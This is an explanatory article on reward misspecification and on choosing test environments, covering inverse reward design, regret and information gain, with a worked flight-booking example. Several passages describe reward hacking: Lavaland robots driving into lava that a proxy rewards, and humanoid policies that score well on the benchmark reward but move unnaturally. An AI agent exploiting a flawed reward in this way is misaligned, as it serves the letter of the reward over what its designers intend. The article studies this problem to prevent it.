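# Choosing test environments that reveal a wrong reward function

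## Reward functions, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number assigned by a rule called the reward function, which might add points for reaching a destination and subtract points for every minute lost. Planning software, which computes good actions instead of learning them, also uses reward functions. The person who writes the function is called the designer, and usually wants the agent to do what they intend without further instruction.

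A reward function can work in every situation its designer tested and still produce the wrong behaviour in a new one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so her reward favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She included no penalty for lava because there was none where she tested, and the robot drives straight into lava when it encounters some. More testing on grass and dirt would not have revealed the problem, because a reward with a lava penalty and one without it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava. She needed to test in a different environment, but it is hard to know which one, because a simulator can generate far more environments than any engineer has time to inspect.

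### Environments and rewards

An environment is a decision problem without the reward. In the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, usually with a starting state and a time limit. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane, and each placement of the other cars and the traffic cones is a separate environment. A policy gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs.

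Designers rarely score trajectories directly. They first define features, which are numbers measured on a trajectory, and then add the features up with weights:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, each φ is a feature and each w is the weight the designer gives that feature. He and Dragan's driving reward has six features: deviation from a target speed, control effort, distance from the centre of the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and distance off the road. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so only their relative sizes matter.

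In practice, people usually write reward functions as weighted sums of features. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight used a weighted sum. Most of the reward code that language models generate also takes this form, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). The form is flexible because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the trajectory, but the sum cannot include a quantity for which nobody has defined a feature.

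The true reward is the reward function that would produce the behaviour the designer wants in every environment. Nobody has written this function down, and the designer instead writes a proxy reward, which may match the true reward only in the environments the designer considered. Reward misspecification is a difference between the two that changes which behaviour is best in some environment.

He and Dragan explicitly assume that a true reward exists. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this assumption in some cases. A person may want a decision rule not to harm one group disproportionately, and which decision satisfies that preference in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others. A reward that scores each case separately cannot express this preference. The assumption seems mild for lane changes and plane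 tickets.

### A flight-booking example

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem using a program that buys plane tickets. In a slightly altered version of that example, the traveller's reward falls by 1 for every dollar of the fare, 5 for every stop, and an unknown amount for flying at night. The unknown amount is 0, 3 or 6, each with probability 1/3, so there are three candidates for the true reward function, which differ only in the weight on night flights. Each environment offers two flights, and a policy picks one.

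The designer starts with a proxy reward that counts only price. The first environment offers a nonstop day flight at $7 and a one-stop day flight at $6, and the program buys the $6 ticket. The traveller would lose 11 on that flight, 6 for the price and 5 for the stop, but only 7 on the nonstop. The designer notices and adds a penalty of 5 per stop, and the program switches to the $7 flight, which is the best choice under all three candidates. The proxy now appears correct, although it still gives night flights no weight.

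The second environment offers a nonstop night flight at $6 and a nonstop day flight at $8. With the same proxy, the program buys the night flight.

| Flight | Loss under the proxy | True loss if the night penalty is 0 | True loss if it is 3 | True loss if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment: nonstop, day, $7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| First environment: one stop, day, $6 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
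| Second environment: nonstop, night, $6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Second environment: nonstop, day, $8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the true penalty is 3, the traveller loses 9 when 8 was available. The difference, 9 − 8 = 1, is the regret: the true reward lost by acting on the proxy instead of on the true reward. For a reward with weights w in an environment M,

Regret(w, M) = R\*(best trajectory in M under R\*) − R\*(best trajectory in M under w)

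where R\* is the true reward. Regret is never negative. In the second environment it would be 4 if the true penalty were 6, and zero if the penalty were 0, in which case forgetting about night flights did no harm.

The second environment is a distinguishing environment, meaning that two candidate rewards recommend different behaviour in it. A traveller who does not mind flying at night should take the $6 flight, but a traveller with either of the other two penalties should not. The traveller's answer there would therefore provide a calculable amount of information, while an answer in the first environment would provide none. An edge case is an environment in which optimising the current proxy causes high regret. Whether the second environment is also an edge case depends on the true penalty, which the designer does not know.

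Regret is a better guide to a faulty reward than a low score. On a day when every flight costs $400 or more, the traveller loses at least 400 whatever the program does, but a program that picks the best flight has a regret of zero. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) makes this argument for software that manages network traffic. Poor performance is no evidence of a flaw when no controller could succeed, so the method searches for conditions in which the controller performs worse than it could have. However, computing regret requires the true reward. Researchers can supply one in a simulation, but with a real designer they have to find a substitute.

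### The design loop

The ticket designer followed the usual process for designing a reward, which He and Dragan describe as a chain. The designer starts with a set of environments and writes a proxy reward that works in them. When the proxy fails in a new environment, the designer adds that environment to the set and revises the proxy. This repeats, possibly until well after deployment. At every stage the system acts as if the latest proxy were the true reward.

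Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. Five of them could see only the total reward that their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups were tiny and the error bars wide, but the results suggest that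 tuning eight weights by hand is slow and difficult.

Experts also write faulty reward functions for much smaller problems. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the task is to keep it fed for as many steps as possible. The reward consists of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Yet 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy departs significantly from the task. They tended to rate each situation by how good it looked, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. For example, if the reward is the same for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink.

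Language models can now run the reward design loop themselves. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a model proposes several rewards, the system trains and evaluates a policy on each, and the model revises the best one. In one round of a system named Eureka, eight proposed rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm led to success rates from 0% to 89%. Automating the loop saves a great deal of labour, but it still selects rewards by their scores in the environments it includes. On two benchmark tasks where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the later ones mostly adjusted coefficients.

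### Development and held-out environments

When a designer revises a reward function until it works in a set of environments, its success there is almost guaranteed, so it is weak evidence about how the reward will perform elsewhere. Researchers therefore separate development environments, where the designer can test the reward while still writing it, from held-out environments, which they use only to judge the finished reward.

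The corresponding problem for policies is well documented. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 video game levels and tested them on new levels from the same distribution. Even the agents trained on 16,000 levels did noticeably worse on the new ones. A reward function with eight weights is much less able than a neural network to memorise its training cases, but it can still lack a feature, and it will then be wrong in environments where that feature matters.

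A held-out set loses its value if the designer keeps consulting it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated use, with each new attempt depending on earlier results, can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out data. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Sun, Zeng and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a classification program over 200 rounds and judged every change on the same evaluation set. Under the acceptance rules they compared, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements when checked on separate data. The figure fell to zero with their own method, which showed the model only which changes had passed and required stronger evidence as the rounds went on.

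Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) offer contrary evidence in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 classifiers to measure the harm from choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, directly on the test data. The practice inflated results on every benchmark, but the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

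Reward design is probably less forgiving than that. Fregonara and colleagues drew their candidate settings at random, without looking at earlier results, and their test examples came from the same pool as the rest. A reward designer instead looks at a particular failure and writes a fix for it. Once the ticket designer has added a night penalty because of a held-out night flight, that environment is effectively a development environment. Zero regret there is no evidence about whether the reward also omits baggage fees. Keeping test environments separate from development environments also can't make up for poor coverage. He and Dragan caution that if deployment differs drastically from anything in the development set, unanticipated failures can still occur.

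### Average and worst-case regret

A finished reward has a separate regret in each held-out environment. Held-out regret usually means the average of these regrets. The alternative summary is the worst case, which is the largest of them.

Suppose the true night penalty is 3 and there are 50 held-out environments. One of them offers the $6 night flight and the $8 day flight, and in the other 49 the proxy picks the right flight. The average regret is 1/50 = 0.02, and the worst-case regret is 1.

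Average regret does not show how the loss is distributed. A reward that wasted two cents on every booking would also have an average regret of 0.02, and a designer who saw only that number would have little reason to look for a missing feature. The average also depends on the mix of environments as much as on the reward. For a traveller who faces the night-flight choice on half of all trips, the same proxy has an average regret of 0.5.

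Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this weakness of averages in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" usually lead to the same place. Because training never finds an exactly optimal policy, they allow a small tolerance. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that if the environments that distinguish the two goals make up a share of training no larger than the tolerance, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still be within the tolerance on average. Minimising worst-case regret prevents this. If a policy's worst-case regret is within the tolerance of the lowest achievable, its average regret stays within that bound for any later mix of the same environments. However, the proof assumes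 a reliable signal of the true reward in the rare environments, which a reward designer lacks.

Worst-case regret does not depend on how often the worst case occurs. It is 1 whether the traveller meets the awkward choice once in 50 bookings or once in 50 million, and it would also be 1 for a much worse reward function that lost 1 on every booking. A single bizarre environment can determine worst-case regret, so a designer who looks only at this number may spend weeks on a case that never comes up.

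Average and worst-case regret also both depend on whether the held-out set includes an environment that exposes the error. If one environment in 50 offers the night-flight choice and a tester draws 50 at random, there is about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them offers it, and both figures will then be zero. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 150 draws, or about three million if the choice appears in only one environment in a million.

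## A written reward as evidence about the intended one

Random testing can miss a rare error for a long time. But designers usually leave some record of the environments in which they tested the proxy, and this gives a clue about where errors might be. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced with the lava example, uses the proxy and this record to infer which true rewards the designer could have had in mind.

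The premise is that a designer is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the environments she was considering. The proxy's numbers matter only through the behaviour they produce there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". Someone who reads a reward function can similarly ask why the designer preferred it to the alternatives, given the environments she had in mind.

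This fits the trial and error most designers use. They stop when the behaviour looks right, so they have little reason to revisit a weight that never affected it.

### The designer model

The designer model turns the premise into a probability. For a proxy with weights w̃, a true reward R\* and an environment M,

P(w̃ | R\*, M) = exp(β · V(w̃)) / Z(R\*)

V(w̃) is the true reward the agent collects on average when it optimises the proxy in M. The normalising constant Z(R\*) is the sum of exp(β · V) over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

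β measures how reliable the designer is. If β is zero, she is equally likely to write any proxy, whatever she wants. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the proxies that produce the best behaviour. A proxy whose behaviour is worth d less than another's is exp(βd) times less likely, so in this model, the more a mistake worsens behaviour, the rarer it is.

Nobody can directly observe β, the designer's reliability. Mindermann and colleagues warn that setting it too low wastes information and setting it too high can cause overfitting, which here means drawing firm conclusions from an answer that was partly a mistake. In their simulations, they generated the designer's answers with β = 0.5 and interpreted them with the same value, so the assumed reliability was exactly right, as it rarely will be with a human designer.

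The flight-booking example is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the designer has the weights on price and stops right, and can write a night penalty of 0, 3 or 6. The first environment offers only day flights, so all three proxies buy the same ticket, and each has probability 1/3 whatever the true penalty is. In the second environment, a proxy with no night penalty buys the $6 night flight and the other two buy the $8 day flight. With β = 1, the model gives these probabilities there:

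| True night penalty | Designer writes 0 | Designer writes 3 | Designer writes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### From the proxy to a belief

Bayes' rule reverses the model. It multiplies the probability that each candidate had beforehand by the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy:

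P(R\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | R\*, M) · P(R\*)

The result is a probability distribution over candidate true rewards, called the belief. If the designer writes a penalty of 3 in the second environment, the probabilities of the candidates 0, 3 and 6 change from 1/3 each to about 0.10, 0.41 and 0.48. The candidate 6 becomes slightly more probable than 3, although she wrote 3. Either penalty would have led to the same ticket, so her choice between them carries no information, and a traveller who loses 6 by flying at night has a stronger reason to prevent it. With β = 10, the probability of 0 falls almost to zero and the other two candidates have a probability of 1/2 each. With β = 0.1, the probabilities barely change, to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36.

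If she had tested only in the first environment, the belief would have stayed at 1/3 each, whichever night penalty she wrote. In general, candidates that assign the same values to everything available in the tested environments keep their starting relative probabilities. Candidates that agree only on the best behaviour, like 3 and 6 in the second environment, stay close to their starting ratio and approach it as β grows. The belief therefore remains as uncertain as it was at the start about anything the designer never tested, such as the weight on lava in the lava example.

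This inference depends on the proxy being tied to particular environments. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes, for its own analysis, that the proxy is statistically independent of the environment given the true reward. Under that assumption, knowing where the designer tested would not help identify which weights to distrust. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell pointed out that designers tend to pick development environments to convey what they think is important, and that the original model leaves out this information by treating the environments as given.

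The normalising constant takes the most computation. It is a sum over every proxy the designer could have chosen, and each term requires a planner to work out how the agent would behave under that proxy. A designer who sets six continuous weights has infinitely many proxies to choose from. The constant can't be left out, because it differs between candidate rewards. Without it, a candidate that gave a high value to every trajectory would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

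Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans a trajectory for each, and sums only those terms. The trajectories depend on the proxies and not on the true reward, so a program can store them and rescore them for each candidate true reward, as Mindermann and colleagues do. The other approximation sums over possible trajectories instead of possible proxies. This makes the calculation a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The program works out how the proxy makes the agent behave in the tested environment, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

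### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot optimised the proxy literally, while the other inferred a belief about the intended reward from the proxy and the training map, then used that belief to plan cautiously. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

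In the side-effect condition, the robot had a feature for every terrain, including lava, but the training map contained no lava. The literal robot acted on whatever weight the proxy gave lava, so it could drive straight across it. In the reward-hacking condition, two sensors each reported grass, dirt or target. They always agreed in training, but in the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other as the target. A proxy that relied on the second sensor therefore rewarded lava as if it were the target. Rewards based on either sensor explained the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. It entered lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions.

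A designer who hadn't thought of lava probably wouldn't include a feature for it, so the latent-feature condition removed that feature. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers, drawn from a probability distribution specific to its terrain. The designer intended values of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of these three terrains. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava, with results close to those in the simple conditions. In the other version, a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, and the reward put weights on its output. Every method did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target. The inference was also harder because it had to use a reward that was linear in the raw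 numbers to explain behaviour that depended on the classifier.

No human designed any of these rewards. The researchers picked the proxies at random in the simple conditions and fixed the intended values themselves in the latent one. One robot had both a belief and a cautious planner while the other had neither, so the experiment does not show how much the belief would have helped by itself.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

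It probably would not have helped much. The obvious way to use a belief is to maximise expected reward, which for weighted sums of features is the same as planning with the average weights. Averaging discards the uncertainty, and Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that in practice this differs little from optimising the proxy. For terrain that the designer never considered, the average is whatever the program assumed at the start, so the robot cannot tell whether lava is harmful or would help it reach the target.

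Risk-averse planning instead draws a sample of rewards from the belief and chooses the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them. Suppose the ticket designer has tested only the first environment, so night penalties of 0, 3 and 6 are equally likely, and the program must choose between a nonstop night flight at $4 and a nonstop day flight at $8. With the average penalty of 3, the night flight's price plus penalty is 7, so a program that plans with the average buys it. With the worst-case penalty of 6, the total is 10, so the risk-averse program buys the day flight. That choice leaves the traveller better off by 2 if the true penalty is 6, but worse off by 1 if it is 3 and by 4 if it is 0.

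The method needs a reference point, something that all the sampled rewards must value equally. Adding a constant to every value of a reward changes no behaviour, so the designer's proxy provides no evidence about the constant, but the constant can decide which of the sampled rewards looks worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely for this reason, and they took a long time to find out why. In the ticket example, the $8 day flight already serves as the reference point.

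The reference point also determines what the robot does when it is unsure. If all the candidate rewards assign the same value to the starting state, an uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. If they assign the same value to the average features from training, it tries to reproduce what it experienced there. The second option worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. Someone has to choose the reference point, because the robot's belief about the reward contains no information about which one to use.

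A risk-averse robot avoids whatever is unfamiliar, including things the designer would have loved, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Liampas (2023) calls this problem "blindness to success" in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, which uses similar planners for a robot that keeps updating its belief as it meets batches of new environments. Making the robot less cautious would reduce the problem but let it into the lava, so the only real improvement is to find out what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential.

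Mindermann and colleagues built a method around such questions. The designer chooses between a few rewards that produce different behaviour, and her choice updates the belief. With a short list, she may have to compare two options that are both worse than the best one available, such as two bad flights, which never happens in the original method. However, they asked all their questions about one training environment, and they acknowledge that no question about that environment can reveal the weight of a feature it lacks.

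### One reward for all environments, or one for each

When a designer gets a second environment, she can revise her proxy until it works in both, which is joint design, or write a separate proxy for the new environment alone, which is independent design. The designer model extends to both. For joint design, He and Dragan add up the true value of the behaviour over all the environments:

P(w̃ | R\*, M₁, …, Mₙ) ∝ exp(β · [V₁(w̃) + … + Vₙ(w̃)])

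For independent design, each proxy is a separate piece of evidence and the probabilities multiply:

P(w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ | R\*, M₁, …, Mₙ) = P(w̃₁ | R\*, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | R\*, Mₙ)

An independent ticket designer could penalize stops and ignore night flights in the first environment, then do the reverse in the second. Neither proxy would be safe to use in general, but together they narrow down both weights.

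Both versions assume that the designer's answers are independent given the true reward. This is doubtful for joint design, because a designer who revises a proxy normally starts from the previous one. The formula then counts the older environments again with each revision, whereas independent design counts each environment once. This repeated counting is likely to make the resulting belief more confident than it should be.

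Independent design is also easier for people. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) compared independent and joint design in experiments with online participants. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set the weights of a navigation reward for five grid maps, once for all the maps together and once for each map separately. In the second, 60 people tuned four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. The researchers showed participants the desired trajectory and calculated regret in environments the participants had not seen.

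Across the two experiments, independent design took 51.4% less time on average, led to 69.8% less regret and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. On the grid maps, the average ease-of-use rating was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for joint design. Part of the reduction in regret might have come from the inference, since a jointly designed reward is usually optimised directly. Ratner and colleagues therefore also treated the joint rewards as evidence and inferred a belief from them. This reduced the regret from joint design on the grid maps, but independent design remained significantly better in both experiments.

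In three follow-up experiments on grid maps, with 80 participants each, the gains from independent design were smaller, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Independent design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, the designer had to consider every weight on every map. Independent design saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

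One of these experiments is also relevant to choosing test environments. The researchers measured how many rewards would produce the desired route on each map. Participants took longer on maps where few rewards did, but those maps led to lower regret on new maps. When only a few rewards work in an environment, finding one is strong evidence about the true reward. An environment where writing a reward is easy may provide little evidence, because almost any reward might work there.

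The participants copied a route that someone else had chosen, whereas real designers have to decide for themselves what good behaviour looks like. Ratner and colleagues gave them the route so that everyone had the same goal. They also left open how to choose a moderate number of environments from the very large sets that robotics projects usually have.

### Designers who make systematic errors

The designer model assumes that designers' mistakes are random, and less likely the worse their consequences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may have consistent biases, and the food-and-water experiment by Booth and colleagues suggests what these might look like. Of the 30 experts, 83% submitted a reward that captured the task when the food and water were in adjacent corners of the grid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

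Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, since many of the rewards were right in some environments and wrong in others. That is a good reason not to interpret a written reward literally. However, the experiment compares easy and hard layouts, so it does not directly test the premise of inverse reward design, which is about the difference between layouts the designer had considered and those she had not.

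These errors came from a habit of rating each situation on its own, which 83% of the experts showed. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. These are fairly reasonable as ratings, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever. A program that applied the designer model would calculate that policy and assign more probability to rewards that favour endless drinking. The higher the reliability it assigned to the expert, the larger this increase would be. Treating the four numbers as ratings would have come closer to what the expert wanted. The habit persisted even though the experts tried about four different rewards each before submitting one.

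*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a closely related mistake, in which the designer rewards a step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself. In its main example, even a small reward for the intermediate step can make the best policy stay there and never finish the task. Writing a separate proxy for each environment would not help if the designer repeated this mistake in all of them, because the proxies would agree and multiplying their probabilities would increase confidence in the wrong reward.

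Errors that differ between sources can at least be detected, because they make the sources conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, studied two rewards that conflict because a model behind one of them is wrong. In that situation, their algorithm falls back on a broader but less informative belief about the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids modelling how the designer chose the proxy. People compare trajectories from a policy trained on the proxy with trajectories from a reference policy, and the algorithm lowers the reward only where the proxy set it too high. That could plausibly catch the endless drinking if it appears in the trajectories people see.

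The damage from a wrong model of the designer depends on how wrong the model is. The evidence comes from work on inferring rewards from demonstrations, which applies here because one approximation to inverse reward design treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people who look only a few steps ahead. In one grid, such a person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. Using the wrong model of the person hurt the inference far more than changing the kind of irrationality did.

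Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied smaller errors. They proved that when actions are continuous, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward weights are badly wrong. The proof makes this person deviate from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also proved that the expected squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, assuming, roughly, that if increasing a weight makes someone like an action less, increasing it further never makes them like it more. Their experiments, including one with real human demonstrations, supported this second result.

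The bound applies to the weights, but a designer cares about regret. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify a small disagreement between the inferred and the true reward, so a designer can't bound the resulting loss without knowing something about the environments where the agent will act.

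## Measuring how informative an environment is

A program that keeps a probability distribution over candidate reward functions can calculate how much the designer's answer in a new environment is likely to narrow that distribution. It can do this for many environments before asking her anything, then show her the one where her answer is likely to narrow it most.

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) proposes scoring an experiment in advance by how much information it is expected to provide about an unknown quantity, given a probability distribution for what the experimenter already knows. Lindley applied the measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian experimental design, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists applications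 in psychology, physics and neuroscience. In reward design, the environment is the experiment, the proxy reward that the designer writes is its result, and the true reward is the unknown quantity.

### Entropy and information gain

Lindley's measure builds on Claude Shannon's work on information, in which entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

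H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The traveller's three possible night penalties, 0, 3 and 6, start with a probability of 1/3 each, so their entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

The information gain of an environment M is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief when the designer answers:

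IG(M) = H(R\*) − Σ P(a | M) · H(R\* | a, M)

The sum covers every answer a she might give. H(R\* | a, M) is the entropy of the belief after that answer. P(a | M) is the probability of the answer, which the program computes by averaging the designer model over its current belief.

A single answer can make the belief more uncertain. If a program assigns a 90% probability to a traveller not minding night flights, and she then pays extra to avoid one, that probability may fall to near 50%. But the entropy never rises when averaged over all her possible answers, so information gain is never negative.

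The same quantity can be calculated from the answers instead of the rewards:

IG(M) = H(a | M) − Σ P(R\*) · H(a | R\*, M)

Here H(a | M) is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the sum is how unpredictable it would be, on average, to someone who knew the true reward. The two formulas agree because the answer and the reward carry the same amount of information about each other.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, recommended calculating from answers because it usually takes less computation. With 64 environments and ten possible answers in each, calculating from rewards requires 640 updated beliefs, while calculating from answers uses only the current belief. It also shows that in a good environment, each candidate reward predicts the answer confidently, but different candidates predict different answers.

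### Answers that are only noisy

Choosing the environment where the designer's answer is hardest to predict can fail, as the flight-booking example shows. In the first environment, every night penalty leads to the same $7 ticket, so in the designer model the designer writes 0, 3 or 6 with equal probability. Her answer has an entropy of 1.585 bits, the maximum for three options. Someone who knew her true penalty would find the answer just as hard to predict, so the program subtracts 1.585 bits and the information gain is zero.

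The second environment has a $6 night flight and an $8 day flight. With a designer reliability of β = 1, the entropy of the answer is 1.584 bits. A program that selected environments only for unpredictable answers would therefore choose the first environment by a tiny margin, although nothing the designer writes there can reveal her night penalty.

Houlsby and colleagues describe the same problem in classification, where programs that don't distinguish noise from ignorance keep selecting the noisiest examples. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that has no idea how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range if the owner were perfectly consistent, but a real owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

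Bıyık and colleagues compare information gain with a popular alternative called volume removal, which favours questions whose answers are expected to eliminate the most probability from the belief, before the belief is rescaled to add up to 1. They proved that a question with identical options is among the best possible under volume removal, whereas under information gain it scores zero, the lowest possible score. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for good questions tended to settle on other questions. In their simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning, and people in a user study found the questions easier.

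These measures depend on the designer model, because it determines how much of an answer counts as noise. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the approach works only as well as the model matches reality, and that simple rules of thumb can be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

### Three environments for the ticket designer

Adding a third environment, with a $6 night flight and a $10 day flight, makes it possible to fully determine the traveller's penalty. All flights in the second and third environments are nonstop.

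| Environment | Best flight if the penalty is 0 | If it is 3 | If it is 6 | Information gain, perfect designer | Information gain, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: $7 nonstop or $6 one-stop, both by day | $7 | $7 | $7 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Second: $6 night or $8 day | Night | Day | Day | 0.918 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Third: $6 night or $10 day | Night | Night | Day | 0.918 bits | 0.42 bits |

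In the second environment, the expected reduction in entropy is 0.918 bits. With probability 1/3, an agent optimizing the designer's reward buys the night flight. A perfect designer would write a reward that leads to this choice only if her true penalty were 0, so no uncertainty would remain. With probability 2/3, the agent buys the day flight, which leaves penalties of 3 and 6 equally likely, or 1 bit of entropy. The expected remaining entropy is 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits, and subtracting this from the initial 1.585 bits gives 0.918.

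A designer with β = 1 makes enough mistakes to lose more than half of this. For example, if her true penalty is 0, she has a 21% chance of writing a reward that leads to buying the day flight anyway.

The information gain also depends on which rewards the designer can choose from. If the program offers her only penalties of 0 and 3 in the second environment, the information gain at β = 1 rises from 0.42 to 0.47 bits. Penalties of 3 and 6 both lead to the day flight there, so when all three are on the list, a designer who answers carelessly will tend to end up with the day flight whatever she wants. Removing the duplicate reduces this bias.

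No single choice between two flights can identify the penalty, because a perfect designer's answer distinguishes only two cases. It provides at most 1 bit, and the initial belief has 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The second and third environments together can identify the penalty. A penalty of 0 leads to the night flight in both, a penalty of 3 leads to the day flight only in the second, and a penalty of 6 leads to the day flight in both.

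The program does not always need both the second and third environments. If the designer's reward leads to buying the night flight in the second environment, the penalty must be 0, and the information gain of the third environment drops from 0.918 bits to zero. If it leads to buying the day flight, the gain rises to 1 bit. The score therefore depends on both the environment and the program's current belief, so the program has to recalculate it after every answer.

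With a noisy designer, two environments are not enough. If β = 1 and the program offers two rewards each time, one for each flight, her answers in the second and third environments together provide about 0.73 bits, less than half of what the program needs. Asking about the second environment twice would provide almost as much, 0.70 bits, because the repeated answer helps correct a slip. A perfect designer's repeated answer would add no information. In this example, a new environment is much more informative than a repeated one only when the answers are reliable. The 0.70 figure is probably too high, because the model assumes that slips are independent, and someone who misreads a departure time once may well misread it again.

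### He and Dragan's algorithm

He and Dragan turned this criterion into a program that helps people design rewards. They had earlier summarised the reasoning behind it in a workshop talk, *Assistive Robust Reward Design* (Dragan and He, 2020). If the current proxy is evidence about the true reward, the next revision will be too, and the program can influence how useful that evidence is by choosing the next environment.

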